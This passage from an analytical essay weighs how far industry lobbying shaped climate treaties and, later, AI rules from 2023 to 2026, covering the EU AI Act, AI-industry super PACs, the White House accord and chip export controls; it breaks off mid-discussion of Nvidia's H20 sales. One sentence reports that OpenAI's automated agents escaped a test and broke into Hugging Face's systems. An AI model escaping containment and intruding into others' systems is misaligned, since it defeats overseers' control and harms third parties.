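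One common explanation is that DuPont expected to profit from substitutes. It had researched them in the late 1970s and largely stopped around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely. By 1986 it knew of promising chemicals but had none ready to sell in quantity. They would cost much more than CFCs, so there would be almost no market for them unless governments restricted CFCs, as a treaty would. Some European officials suspected that DuPont wanted a treaty only to create this market, and that it already had substitutes ready. The suspicion seems exaggerated, since the company's British rival, ICI, brought a leading substitute to market at about the same time. DuPont needed only to expect that it could compete in the new market, which was reasonable given its research staff.

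The prospect of American regulation explains the timing better. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and a lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council had given the Environmental Protection Agency a 1987 deadline to decide on further controls. DuPont therefore faced a serious risk that the US government would restrict its production while ICI and the French producers carried on, whereas a treaty would bind them as well.

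Liability probably mattered less, though it is hard to rule out. A thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer, and a company that kept selling CFCs after the science became clear might have faced lawsuits. But no particular lawsuit forced DuPont's decision, and the same fear had not changed its position in the 1970s. CFCs also brought in only about $600 million a year, roughly 2 percent of DuPont's sales, so the company had far less to lose by dropping them than a coal company would by giving up coal.

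DuPont did not take the same attitude toward carbon as it had toward CFCs. In July 1989, 16 months after it promised to phase out CFCs, one of its representatives testified for the Global Climate Coalition. European governments were not always ahead of the United States either, and they resisted deep CFC cuts that their producers disliked. These cases suggest what an industry stands to lose matters more than whether a company or country is generally friendly to the environment.

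The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to none in March 1988. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, so it would almost certainly have failed the Byrd–Hagel test of commitments "within the same compliance period". Senators were evidently willing to accept easier terms for poor countries in some treaties, but not in a climate treaty that was expensive and that powerful industries opposed. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of expense from that of lobbying, because the ozone treaty was also cheap compared with the skin cancers it would prevent in the United States.

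### An estimate for one bill

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of lobbying on climate policy is *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (Meng and Rode, 2019), which examines the Waxman–Markey bill. American companies have to disclose what they spend on lobbying, but what they say about whether they want a bill may be misleading. Meng and Rode therefore used share prices to identify which companies stood to gain or lose from it.

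Meng and Rode estimated how much investors expected a US cap-and-trade law to change the value of listed companies, then compared those estimates with the companies' lobbying records. They used the prices of bets made in 2009 and 2010 on whether the law would be adopted, which gave a running estimate of its chances. If a company's shares usually fell 0.2 percent relative to the market when those chances rose by 10 percentage points, investors apparently expected the law to reduce the company's value by about 2 percent. Companies that expected larger gains or losses spent more on lobbying. The largest spenders included General Electric, which stood to gain, according to a Carbon Brief article republished by Skeptical Science.

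The economists then modeled lobbying as a contest in which each side's spending changes the bill's chance of passing. They found that a dollar from companies expecting losses hurt the bill's chances more than a dollar from expected winners helped. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* reports that lobbying overall lowered the bill's chances by 13 percentage points, from 55 to 42 percent. The bill would have prevented roughly $460 billion in climate damage, so the 13-point drop had an expected cost of about $60 billion.

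By the same estimates, lobbying probably did not cause the bill's defeat. The bill had a 45 percent chance of failing without lobbying and a 58 percent chance with it. If lobbying could only have hurt the bill, then in 45 of every 58 cases in which it failed, it would have failed anyway, which leaves about a 22 percent chance that lobbying caused the defeat. This is a large effect for a few hundred million dollars, but smaller than many accounts of the defeat imply.

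Even 22 percent is uncertain. The analysis left out private companies and advocacy groups. The listed companies it covered accounted for about 86 percent of the lobbying expenditure, according to McMahon in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*. The BP oil spill, the rise of the Tea Party and Senator Edward Kennedy's death also affected the bill's chances, and the economists could not fully separate their effects. Most importantly, the 13 points come from the contest model. The economists had data on who lobbied and what they stood to gain or lose, but they could not observe what the same Congress would have done without the lobbying.

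Meng and Rode did not establish why opponents were more effective. Perhaps it is easier to stop a bill in Congress than to pass one. Their university research group, emLab, notes that lobbying has diminishing returns and that carefully choosing which companies receive free allowances could improve a future bill's chances. The U.S. Climate Action Partnership had tried something like this, but its members did not have the model when they wrote their proposal.

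### Business influence across many countries

One bill in one legislature is weak evidence about treaties in general. *Business and International Environmental Agreements* (Bernhagen, 2008) compared how 35 rich democracies ratified and complied with environmental treaties. It tested whether business power came from how well business organises, how much the economy depends on it, or how much more it knows than the government does. The knowledge advantage explained the results best. Countries more exposed to trade tended to join fewer treaties, but strong environmental movements could offset this by giving officials another source of information about costs and benefits.

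One would expect this if the cost models of the 1990s influenced governments. Australian ministers, for example, had ABARE's estimates of the cost of cutting emissions but no estimates of climate damage. But countries with strong environmental groups probably also have voters who care more about the environment, and those voters could make ratification more likely even if the groups told ministers nothing new. This explanation is difficult to rule out with only 35 countries.

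In *Sectors, Pollution, and Trade*, Genovese (2019) questioned whether heavy emitters oppose climate treaties. Serbia's power industry supported international rules, partly because it hoped to join a European carbon market with plenty of cheap credits. Indonesia's forestry association, from a cleaner industry, was reluctant to support them. Genovese argued that emissions matter mainly in industries that trade a lot. A power company that sells only at home can pass on the cost of a treaty to its customers, but an exporter that raises its prices may lose customers to foreign rivals.

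Genovese first examined 73 statements that business associations submitted to the UNFCCC between 2007 and 2014. A computer program sorted the words into topics, including a vague one ("carbon", "mitigation", "nation") and a more specific one ("market", "risk", "cost"). Companies rarely say outright that they oppose climate action, so Genovese treated vagueness as a sign of reluctance. High emissions alone made no difference to the language, but associations from industries with both high emissions and a lot of trade were vaguer, especially if their industries exported. However, 68 of the 73 statements came from OECD countries, and an association can also be vague because its members disagree.

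Genovese then scored 115 governments on 43 negotiating issues, using the reports they sent to the UNFCCC in 2001–2004 and 2008–2011. Governments were less cooperative where agriculture, mining or manufacturing both emitted a lot and traded a lot. Neither a sector's emissions nor its trade predicted a government's position by itself. For example, Nigeria and Botswana each got about a quarter of their emissions from farming, but Nigeria became a much bigger trader of farm goods and took a less cooperative position.

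In the first period, the United States scores among the most cooperative countries, close to Belgium and Germany, although Bush had just rejected Kyoto. A government's official reports can evidently be quite different from what it will agree to. Genovese also did not measure lobbying in this part of the study. A government would get the same score whether it protected its exporters because they asked it to or because it had worked out for itself that the country would lose exports.

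Companies in the same industry often disagree about climate policy, and sector averages hide this. BP supported cap and trade in 2009 while ExxonMobil did not, and Alcoa supported climate policy while another aluminium company, Noranda, threatened to move to Mexico. In *Enemy of my enemy*, Amanda Kennard (2020) argues that a company may support a costly rule if it expects the rule to hurt its domestic competitors more. A strict law can therefore have business support even if it raises costs for every company.

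### Free-riding or conflict at home?

*Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), by the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger, challenges the free-riding explanation most directly. It argues that domestic conflict between those who gain from climate policy and those who lose from it explains more of what governments do than free-riding does. If governments were mainly worried about free-riders, they would cut emissions when others cut, stop when others stop, and do little without an enforceable treaty. Aklin and Mildenberger found little evidence that governments behave this way. Governments have often adopted climate policies without waiting for others, and abandoned them after losing a fight or an election at home.

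Australia's record mostly fits this account. Its parliament passed a carbon price in 2011 although the United States had no such law, and repealed it in 2014 because of a domestic election. Europe's decision to proceed with Kyoto also fits.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment: Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, dispute the argument against free-riding. The evidence may not be enough to reject it. For example, suppose a tonne of emissions does $50 of damage worldwide, $5 of it in one country. That country gains from every cut that costs less than $5 a tonne, so it makes those cuts without a treaty and regardless of what its neighbours do. It is still free-riding, because it refuses the cuts costing between $5 and $50 a tonne that would benefit the world as a whole.

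The example makes free-riding harder to test, but also much less useful for explaining Kyoto. Free-riding can't explain why Australia's position changed in a single day in 2007, since Australia's share of the damage did not change. Domestic conflict probably explains most changes in a country's position over time, while free-riding may explain why nearly all countries do less than the world needs.

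*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, by Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, reports three experiments in ten large emitting countries. Hearing that another government had promised to act increased public support for ambitious policy only when the promise was unconditional. Foreign action therefore seems to matter to voters, but a pledge that depends on what everyone else does, like Australia's at Copenhagen, may not increase support in other countries. Public support is also only indirect evidence of what governments tell their negotiators to do.

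Other researchers think both theories are incomplete. *Global climate policy beyond the Paris Agreement* describes a third approach, "existential politics", in which the owners of coal mines or coastal property fight to preserve the value of their assets. Helen Milner of Princeton objects that the established theories neglect how unevenly warming will hurt people. A country's position could change because its farmers start losing crops, even if its coal lobby stays just as strong.

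#### Carbon interests in both parties

Mildenberger's book *Carbon Captured* (2020) helps explain why a new party in power often changes climate policy less than one would expect. Comparing Norway, the United States and Australia, he found that carbon-intensive industries such as coal and aluminium are represented in right-wing parties by business and in left-wing parties by trade unions. These industries therefore have a voice in government whichever side is in power, which he calls "double representation".

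The Byrd–Hagel Resolution, which had Democratic sponsors and union support, fits his account. Double representation also makes it harder to treat ideology as a rival explanation to industry influence. A left-wing party may believe in climate action and still design a weak policy because its unions want one. But three rich democracies are a small sample. Miners also have a legitimate interest in keeping their jobs, so their influence is partly ordinary democratic representation, and only some of it is lobbying in the sense campaigners usually mean.

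Explanations based on lobbying also have to allow for changes over time. According to *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, climate policy was a fairly technical subject with little public appeal until the mid-2010s, and has since become part of mass politics. In the 1990s a few lobbyists could influence a position that most voters had never heard of, whereas a government that now campaigns against climate agreements to win votes needs less persuading from lobbyists.

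### How strong the evidence is

Lobbyists' claims of success deserve very little weight, because lobbyists wrote them to please members and clients. Brulle found that the Global Climate Coalition told the National Association of Manufacturers in 1991 that it had changed energy legislation, and that E. Bruce Harrison's firm boasted that it had "successfully turned the tide" of press coverage. Campaigners who oppose the industry also have reasons to describe it as powerful.

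Brulle adds that the United States took no successful action to limit its emissions while the coalition existed, which is true, but Congress did not pass a cap in the years after it disbanded either. Brulle acknowledges that he studied only one of several coalitions and did not examine its links with conservative think tanks.

The strongest evidence is that lobbying affected the information politicians used. Contracts, funding records and speeches show that industry paid for cost estimates and that politicians used them, and Bernhagen's comparison suggests that this kind of informational advantage matters. The evidence that better information would have changed a government's position is only moderate. The Energy Department's own forecasters also forecast that Kyoto's costs in 2010 would be high, so American officials would have seen some high estimates without the American Petroleum Institute.

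The evidence that lobbying shaped treaty content is moderate and uneven. Lobbyist Don Pearlman's handwriting was reportedly on Kuwait's amendments, which connects him directly to the text, but Kuwait wanted to weaken the treaty anyway. Australia probably got generous Kyoto terms more because it threatened to stay out than because of ABARE's model. Companies seem to have had more success with the domestic rules for meeting a target. Canada's oil producers got a price limit in writing, and Japanese industry kept its voluntary plan.

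The evidence that lobbying changed what countries did is weakest for participation, where the consequences were largest. Industry failed to stop ratification of Kyoto in Europe, Japan and Canada. In Australia it probably helped to delay ratification, though Howard could also cite the American refusal. The US Senate had accepted the ozone treaty, so the two-thirds rule alone is unlikely to have kept the country out of Kyoto, and industry opposition very likely added to the number of senators against it. But coal states, unions and a sceptical president made 67 votes improbable even without industry lobbying, so lobbying probably made a likely American refusal nearly certain.

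## AI developers and government positions on AI rules, 2023–2026

Governments have not yet negotiated a treaty to limit the most capable AI systems, so there is no lobbying over one to study. The nearest cases are three sets of international talks about AI more generally, which produced the European Union's AI Act, a Council of Europe convention and a summit declaration in Paris. The evidence of company influence is much better for the AI Act than for the other two.

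### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the EU AI Act

Although the AI Act is a law, not a treaty, each member government had a national position on it, and the governments had to agree on a text with the European Parliament. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the main dispute was over foundation models, which companies train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to require foundation model developers to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights and democracy. Developers of models like ChatGPT would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

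The largest American technology companies lobbied hard against parts of the EU's draft AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes this in *Byte by byte* (2023), using papers it obtained from the Swedish government. Meta sent governments a 134-page document laid out like the negotiators' working text, with a column for its preferred wording. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts, and Google, Microsoft and Meta objected to the required summary of copyrighted training data. On 13 October 2023, Microsoft asked governments to regulate only the most capable models. Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for those models. Google asked negotiators to reject that tier.

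The American government also lobbied European officials, sending them suggested edits in August 2023. One edit said that the experts checking a model need only be "sufficiently" independent. This was similar to what Microsoft wanted, but milder. The similarity doesn't show where the American officials got the idea.

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023), they proposed codes of conduct with no sanctions at first. Agence Europe reported that developers would publish technical data sheets with each model's intended uses and the results of bias studies, and that the law itself would regulate how people used AI systems. The European Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over this. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed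 the three governments' change of position to pressure from their own AI companies.

Two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had unusually good access to their governments. Mistral had only 22 employees, but its lobbyist was Cédric O, who had been France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. That year he said Europe needed more regulation, even if that made its rules differ from America's. In 2023 he wrote that the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European language models. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). In its lobbying papers, the company asked the government to regulate applications of AI but not the models, and Germany took the same position.

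Representatives of Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, also dined with President Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the state announce a policy based on it the next. Unlike the GCC, he had no parent organisation or client to impress. But it isn't clear which announcement he meant, and it may have been unrelated to the AI Act.

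The companies' requests and the governments' positions matched closely, but both governments also wanted a national AI industry for its own sake. In April 2023, an internal German economy ministry memo recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much press coverage. OpenAI and Microsoft had already been telling EU officials to regulate applications instead of models, so Germany could have heard the argument from them. Mistral and Aleph Alpha probably mattered most because they gave governments domestic companies to protect.

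The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, after 36 hours of talks.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Codes of conduct, no sanctions at first | Binding, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Foundation models in general | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks | Publish technical data sheets | Keep technical documentation, respect copyright and summarise training data |
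| Most capable models | No separate tier based on computing power | No separate tier | Also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |

The three governments did not get self-regulation, but they helped free most developers from the risk duties that the Parliament wanted. The final law presumes that a model belongs in the top tier, where those duties apply, only if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Early in 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory thought that GPT-4 was the only system above this threshold, though companies have trained many larger ones since. Mistral's chief executive called the result "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's said it was fine. The American companies did less well on copyright, because the law kept the requirement to summarise training data.

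Mistral had argued that Europe needed its own AI industry, but in February 2024 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The awkward timing doesn't prove that the two companies were already working together during the AI Act talks.

Lobbying continued after the law passed, because the Commission still had to oversee a code of practice setting out how developers could comply. In a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Meta refused to sign the final code in July 2025, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it.

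### The Council of Europe convention

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how capable an AI system can be.

An early draft of the convention, from 2023, applied to AI systems used by both public bodies and private companies. Under the final text, a state must apply the convention's obligations to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. It must also address the risks from other companies, but it can choose whether to apply the same obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures".

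The change came mainly from governments. The United States, an observer state, led the push to limit companies' duties, and several other governments outside the EU supported it. The European Commission wanted the private sector covered. The Biden administration had an obvious reason of its own, because Congress had passed no general law on private companies' use of AI and a treaty requiring one would have been hard to ratify. American negotiators had faced the same problem with the Paris climate agreement.

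Campaigners saw the influence of American AI companies in the outcome. The companies stood to benefit, but that alone is weak evidence that they applied pressure. Industry representatives and civil society groups attended some of the meetings as observers, but the United States persuaded the other governments to do the drafting in a group that observers could not join. A company could still have briefed its government privately. However, there is no equivalent of Meta's 134-page document to show what a company asked for and who received the request.

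### The Paris summit

In February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. The declaration was not binding, so signing it would not have directly cost American companies anything.

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The Trump administration had been in office for three weeks and had already revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI, so the change of party easily explains its refusal to sign. Many technology executives had courted Trump after his election and may have reinforced his views, but that does not show that any of them asked him not to sign.

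Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the summit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it a missed opportunity because governments had paid too little attention to the risks of powerful AI. The British government made a partly similar complaint when it explained why it had refused to sign the declaration, which it said did not deal adequately with national security or offer enough practical clarity on global governance. Vance thought governments worried too much about safety. He also warned them to be suspicious when a large established company asks for safety rules, since the rules might mainly benefit the company.

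### Lobbying in Washington

American companies must report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. According to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists four years earlier.

| Reported lobbying, 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | $5.9 million | $19.0 million |
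| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million | $2.11 million | $5.7 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million | $1.53 million | $3.7 million |

The first-quarter figures come from Fortune (2026) for Meta and from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) for the other two. The third-quarter figures come from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Google is also among the largest spenders on lobbying, but sources give different totals. For the second quarter, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One gives $5.3 million for its parent company, Alphabet.

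Anthropic spent about as much in three months as the GCC did in 1997, the GCC's highest-spending year, or about half as much after adjusting for inflation. But these totals cover every subject a company lobbies on. Meta's second-quarter lobbying, for example, also concerned online child safety, privacy and energy.

The reports also list the subjects a company raised, but not which side it took. Anthropic listed AI safety standards and export controls, and OpenAI listed security testing of its most advanced models and systems for overseeing AI safety. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that wants stricter rules, told the watchdog group POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), which quotes him, also notes that some of the companies favour more oversight. In the 2026 elections, some of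 the industry's money went to candidates who wanted stricter rules.

### Money against rules and money for them

Most of the election money went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. The largest one favoring lighter rules was Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* found $125 million in funding in official election records.

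Leading the Future does not oppose every AI law. Its announcement (2025) asked for a "consistent national regulatory framework". In practice, it wanted one federal law to replace state laws, many of which were stricter than anything Congress had passed. Meta set up its own committees for state elections and promised one of them "tens of millions" of dollars, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) reported that Google, Meta and other technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of all contributions to outside groups active in California's legislative races.

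Public First was on the other side. Two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded it to support candidates who wanted to regulate AI. Scripps News reported that one of its groups had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. If so, Anthropic gave that group about $40 million, roughly seven times what it reported spending on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

The two sides fought directly over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act, which requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future, which opposed AI rules, spent $8 million to defeat him in a Democratic primary for Congress, and Public First, which supported them, spent $15 million to back him. Bores lost in June 2026 even though Public First had spent nearly twice as much. Voters may have had reasons unrelated to AI.

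After the victory, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ron Conway, the committee's only named Democratic donor, later said he would not give again.

By the November elections, Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 won, and two races were still uncalled soon after the vote. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. These win rates are a poor measure of the spending's effect because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats and both groups largely stayed out of close races in November. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept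 that found only 5 percent of the two biggest networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Leading the Future sometimes lost badly when it took risks. It and a linked committee spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican who then lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The candidates it supported also did not always agree with it. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who came out in favour of state AI rules.

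Public opinion was also turning against the industry. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Democrats won control of the House, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that some Democrats saw the result as a mandate to act against technology companies. The new House members include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote the AI laws of California and Colorado and had Public First's support.

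A spokesman for Leading the Future replied that no AI law could pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Since 41 senators can therefore block an ordinary bill, opponents of AI laws may have the same advantage that Meng and Rode found among opponents of the 2009 climate bill.

Both networks spent this money to influence domestic law, above all whether Congress should override state laws, and none of it was about a treaty. The spending could still affect the US position on a treaty later, because the senators they helped elect would vote on it.

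### Companies asking for rules

BP took seven years to leave the Global Climate Coalition (GCC). AI developers disagreed publicly about AI rules much sooner, and some asked for limits on their own industry.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for slower AI development in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. The same month, OpenAI's automated agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Three days later, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for others to do the same.

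OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, ANI reported. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. According to ETV Bharat, he suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. He apparently thought each company could make that decision for itself.

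#### Sincere concern

There is good evidence that some of this support is sincere. Anthropic has paid to elect politicians who write laws that apply to Anthropic. Wiener's 2025 California law, which the company endorsed before it passed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. It spares most start-ups, so it is a poor way to suppress small competitors. The pressure also comes partly from employees, who embarrassed Brockman into withdrawing his donation to the other side.

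OpenAI lobbied in the third quarter for antitrust protection when companies share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). This is at least consistent with its public position, because it would need something like this protection to coordinate on safety. Antitrust law forbids competitors from restricting output together, so companies that agree to slow down could be breaking it. However, companies that want to limit competition for profit would ask for the same protection.

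#### Shaping the rules or burdening rivals

OpenAI's behaviour in 2023 is some evidence for a more self-interested explanation. In May, Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. The same month he said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. OpenAI had also been urging European officials to regulate applications instead of models. A company can more easily support regulation in general than a particular clause that will apply to it next year.

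In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect developers from burdensome state laws and favoured voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Its call for mandatory national rules in 2026 was a real change, but how much of a concession it was depends on whether states could still pass stricter laws. A mandatory federal law would be stricter than voluntary promises, but if it overrode stronger state laws, developers might end up with fewer duties than before.

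A common slowdown could also protect whoever is ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic were the two largest specialist developers of advanced models, and a company trying to catch up would have more to lose from agreeing to a shared pace. Kennard described this motive, in which a company supports a costly rule because it hurts competitors more. It could explain Meta's position as well as Anthropic's. It explains Musk's less well, since his company was also trying to catch up, although agreeing with an essay on social media required nothing of him.

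Companies had another commercial reason to want written rules. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which had to take models offline while it negotiated. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that rules for releasing new models were among the main subjects of the industry's lobbying that summer. Companies may well prefer a strict law to unpredictable decisions by officials who can stop their products without much warning.

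Amodei can believe that AI is dangerous and also see that a slower race would benefit Anthropic. The most useful evidence of sincerity is therefore a company accepting a burden that its rivals do not have to share. Anthropic's early commitment to outside evaluators is a modest example, because letting them work inside the company burdens it much less than delaying a product would, and OpenAI promised to match the commitment almost at once.

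### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed at the White House to police their own development of AI. The companies promised internal controls, board oversight and outside audits. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The companies that wanted a slower pace and the one that publicly disagreed could thus sign the same document. The accord was closer to what Zuckerberg wanted than to the mandatory rules OpenAI had requested three weeks earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic may have accepted it as a first step, or because a company gains little by refusing a president who can restrict its exports. They may still have wanted a law when they signed.

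In October 2026, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February 2027. One of the force's vice chairs, Scott Kupor, is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders helped fund Leading the Future. His appointment gives opponents of strict rules a sympathetic listener, though he may have held similar views without any lobbying.

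Another vice chair, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating whether AI companies had broken consumer protection law. In October the commission issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about recent security incidents. The commission can ask a court to enforce the subpoenas, unlike the promises in the accord.

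## Chipmakers, export controls and the countries that host them, 2022–2026

Nvidia also signed the White House accord, though its main business is selling chips to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Any limit on advanced AI would probably depend on those chips. Developers can copy or hide software, but training one of the largest models takes many thousands of specialised processors running for weeks or months. A government that wanted to cap training compute would need to know who owned the processors, and it could count them most easily where companies make and sell them.

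Very few companies make the processors that developers use to train AI models. Nvidia designs most of them but has no factories, so it sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Two South Korean companies make most of that memory.

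| Company | Host state | Place in the chain | What it would lose under a limit on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | Designs AI processors | Sales of its main product |
| TSMC | Taiwan | Makes processors for Nvidia and others | Orders for its most advanced chips |
| ASML | Netherlands | Makes the machines that print the circuits | Orders for machines for new factories |
| SK Hynix and Samsung | South Korea | Make high-bandwidth memory (Samsung also makes processors) | Memory orders that follow Nvidia's sales |

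Olson expected firms to organise in this situation, and lobbying costs them almost nothing compared with what is at stake. Infobae put lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at a combined $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026. Subtracting the other two companies' spending leaves about $3.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, and at that rate it takes in $3.9 million in less than six minutes.

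No government has yet capped compute for safety reasons. The closest case is the American export controls on chips, which are meant to keep the United States ahead of China. Unlike a general limit, the controls let a company that cannot sell to China sell to everyone else.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department introduced its first controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022, and tightened them a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia responded each time by designing a weaker chip for China that fell just below the new limit, the second of which was the H20.

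In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the department extended the controls to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, covered large clusters of chips and some of the most advanced models. It put close partners, including the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, in the top tier of countries, which had no cap, and China and other adversaries in the bottom one.

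Most countries were in the middle tier, and each could import only a fixed amount of computing power from 2025 to 2027. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) gives the cap as 790 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, so the cap allowed about 50,000 H100s. Less powerful chips such as the H20 did not count toward the cap.

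Large American cloud companies could build more than this in a middle-tier country if they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The rule was about American security, but it came closer than any earlier export control to a system of national compute caps.

Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule without success. In its public statement, Nvidia said that the rule threatened to "squander America's hard-won technological advantage" and would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. Nvidia did not mention that the rule had an exception for small amounts of processing power. It praised the first Trump administration and looked forward to a return to that administration's policies.

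The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies, as Nvidia had also argued. It added that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, a reason Nvidia's statement had not mentioned.

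Nvidia's lobbying probably wasn't necessary for the withdrawal of the rule, even though the withdrawal followed it. The company had made the same case to the Biden administration and lost. Trump was reversing many of Biden's policies, and in the week he dropped the rule he was in the Gulf announcing AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both middle-tier countries. Allied governments had also objected to the rule. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that month that competing factions in the administration wanted different things, so Nvidia's lobbying may have helped one faction against another.

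In July 2025, officials planned to repeal the rule and impose new restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand at the same time, according to the Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. The department did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued in public and to President Trump that the ban would only help Chinese rivals. In July the administration reversed its position, and in August Trump said Nvidia would hand over 15 percent of its revenue from those sales.

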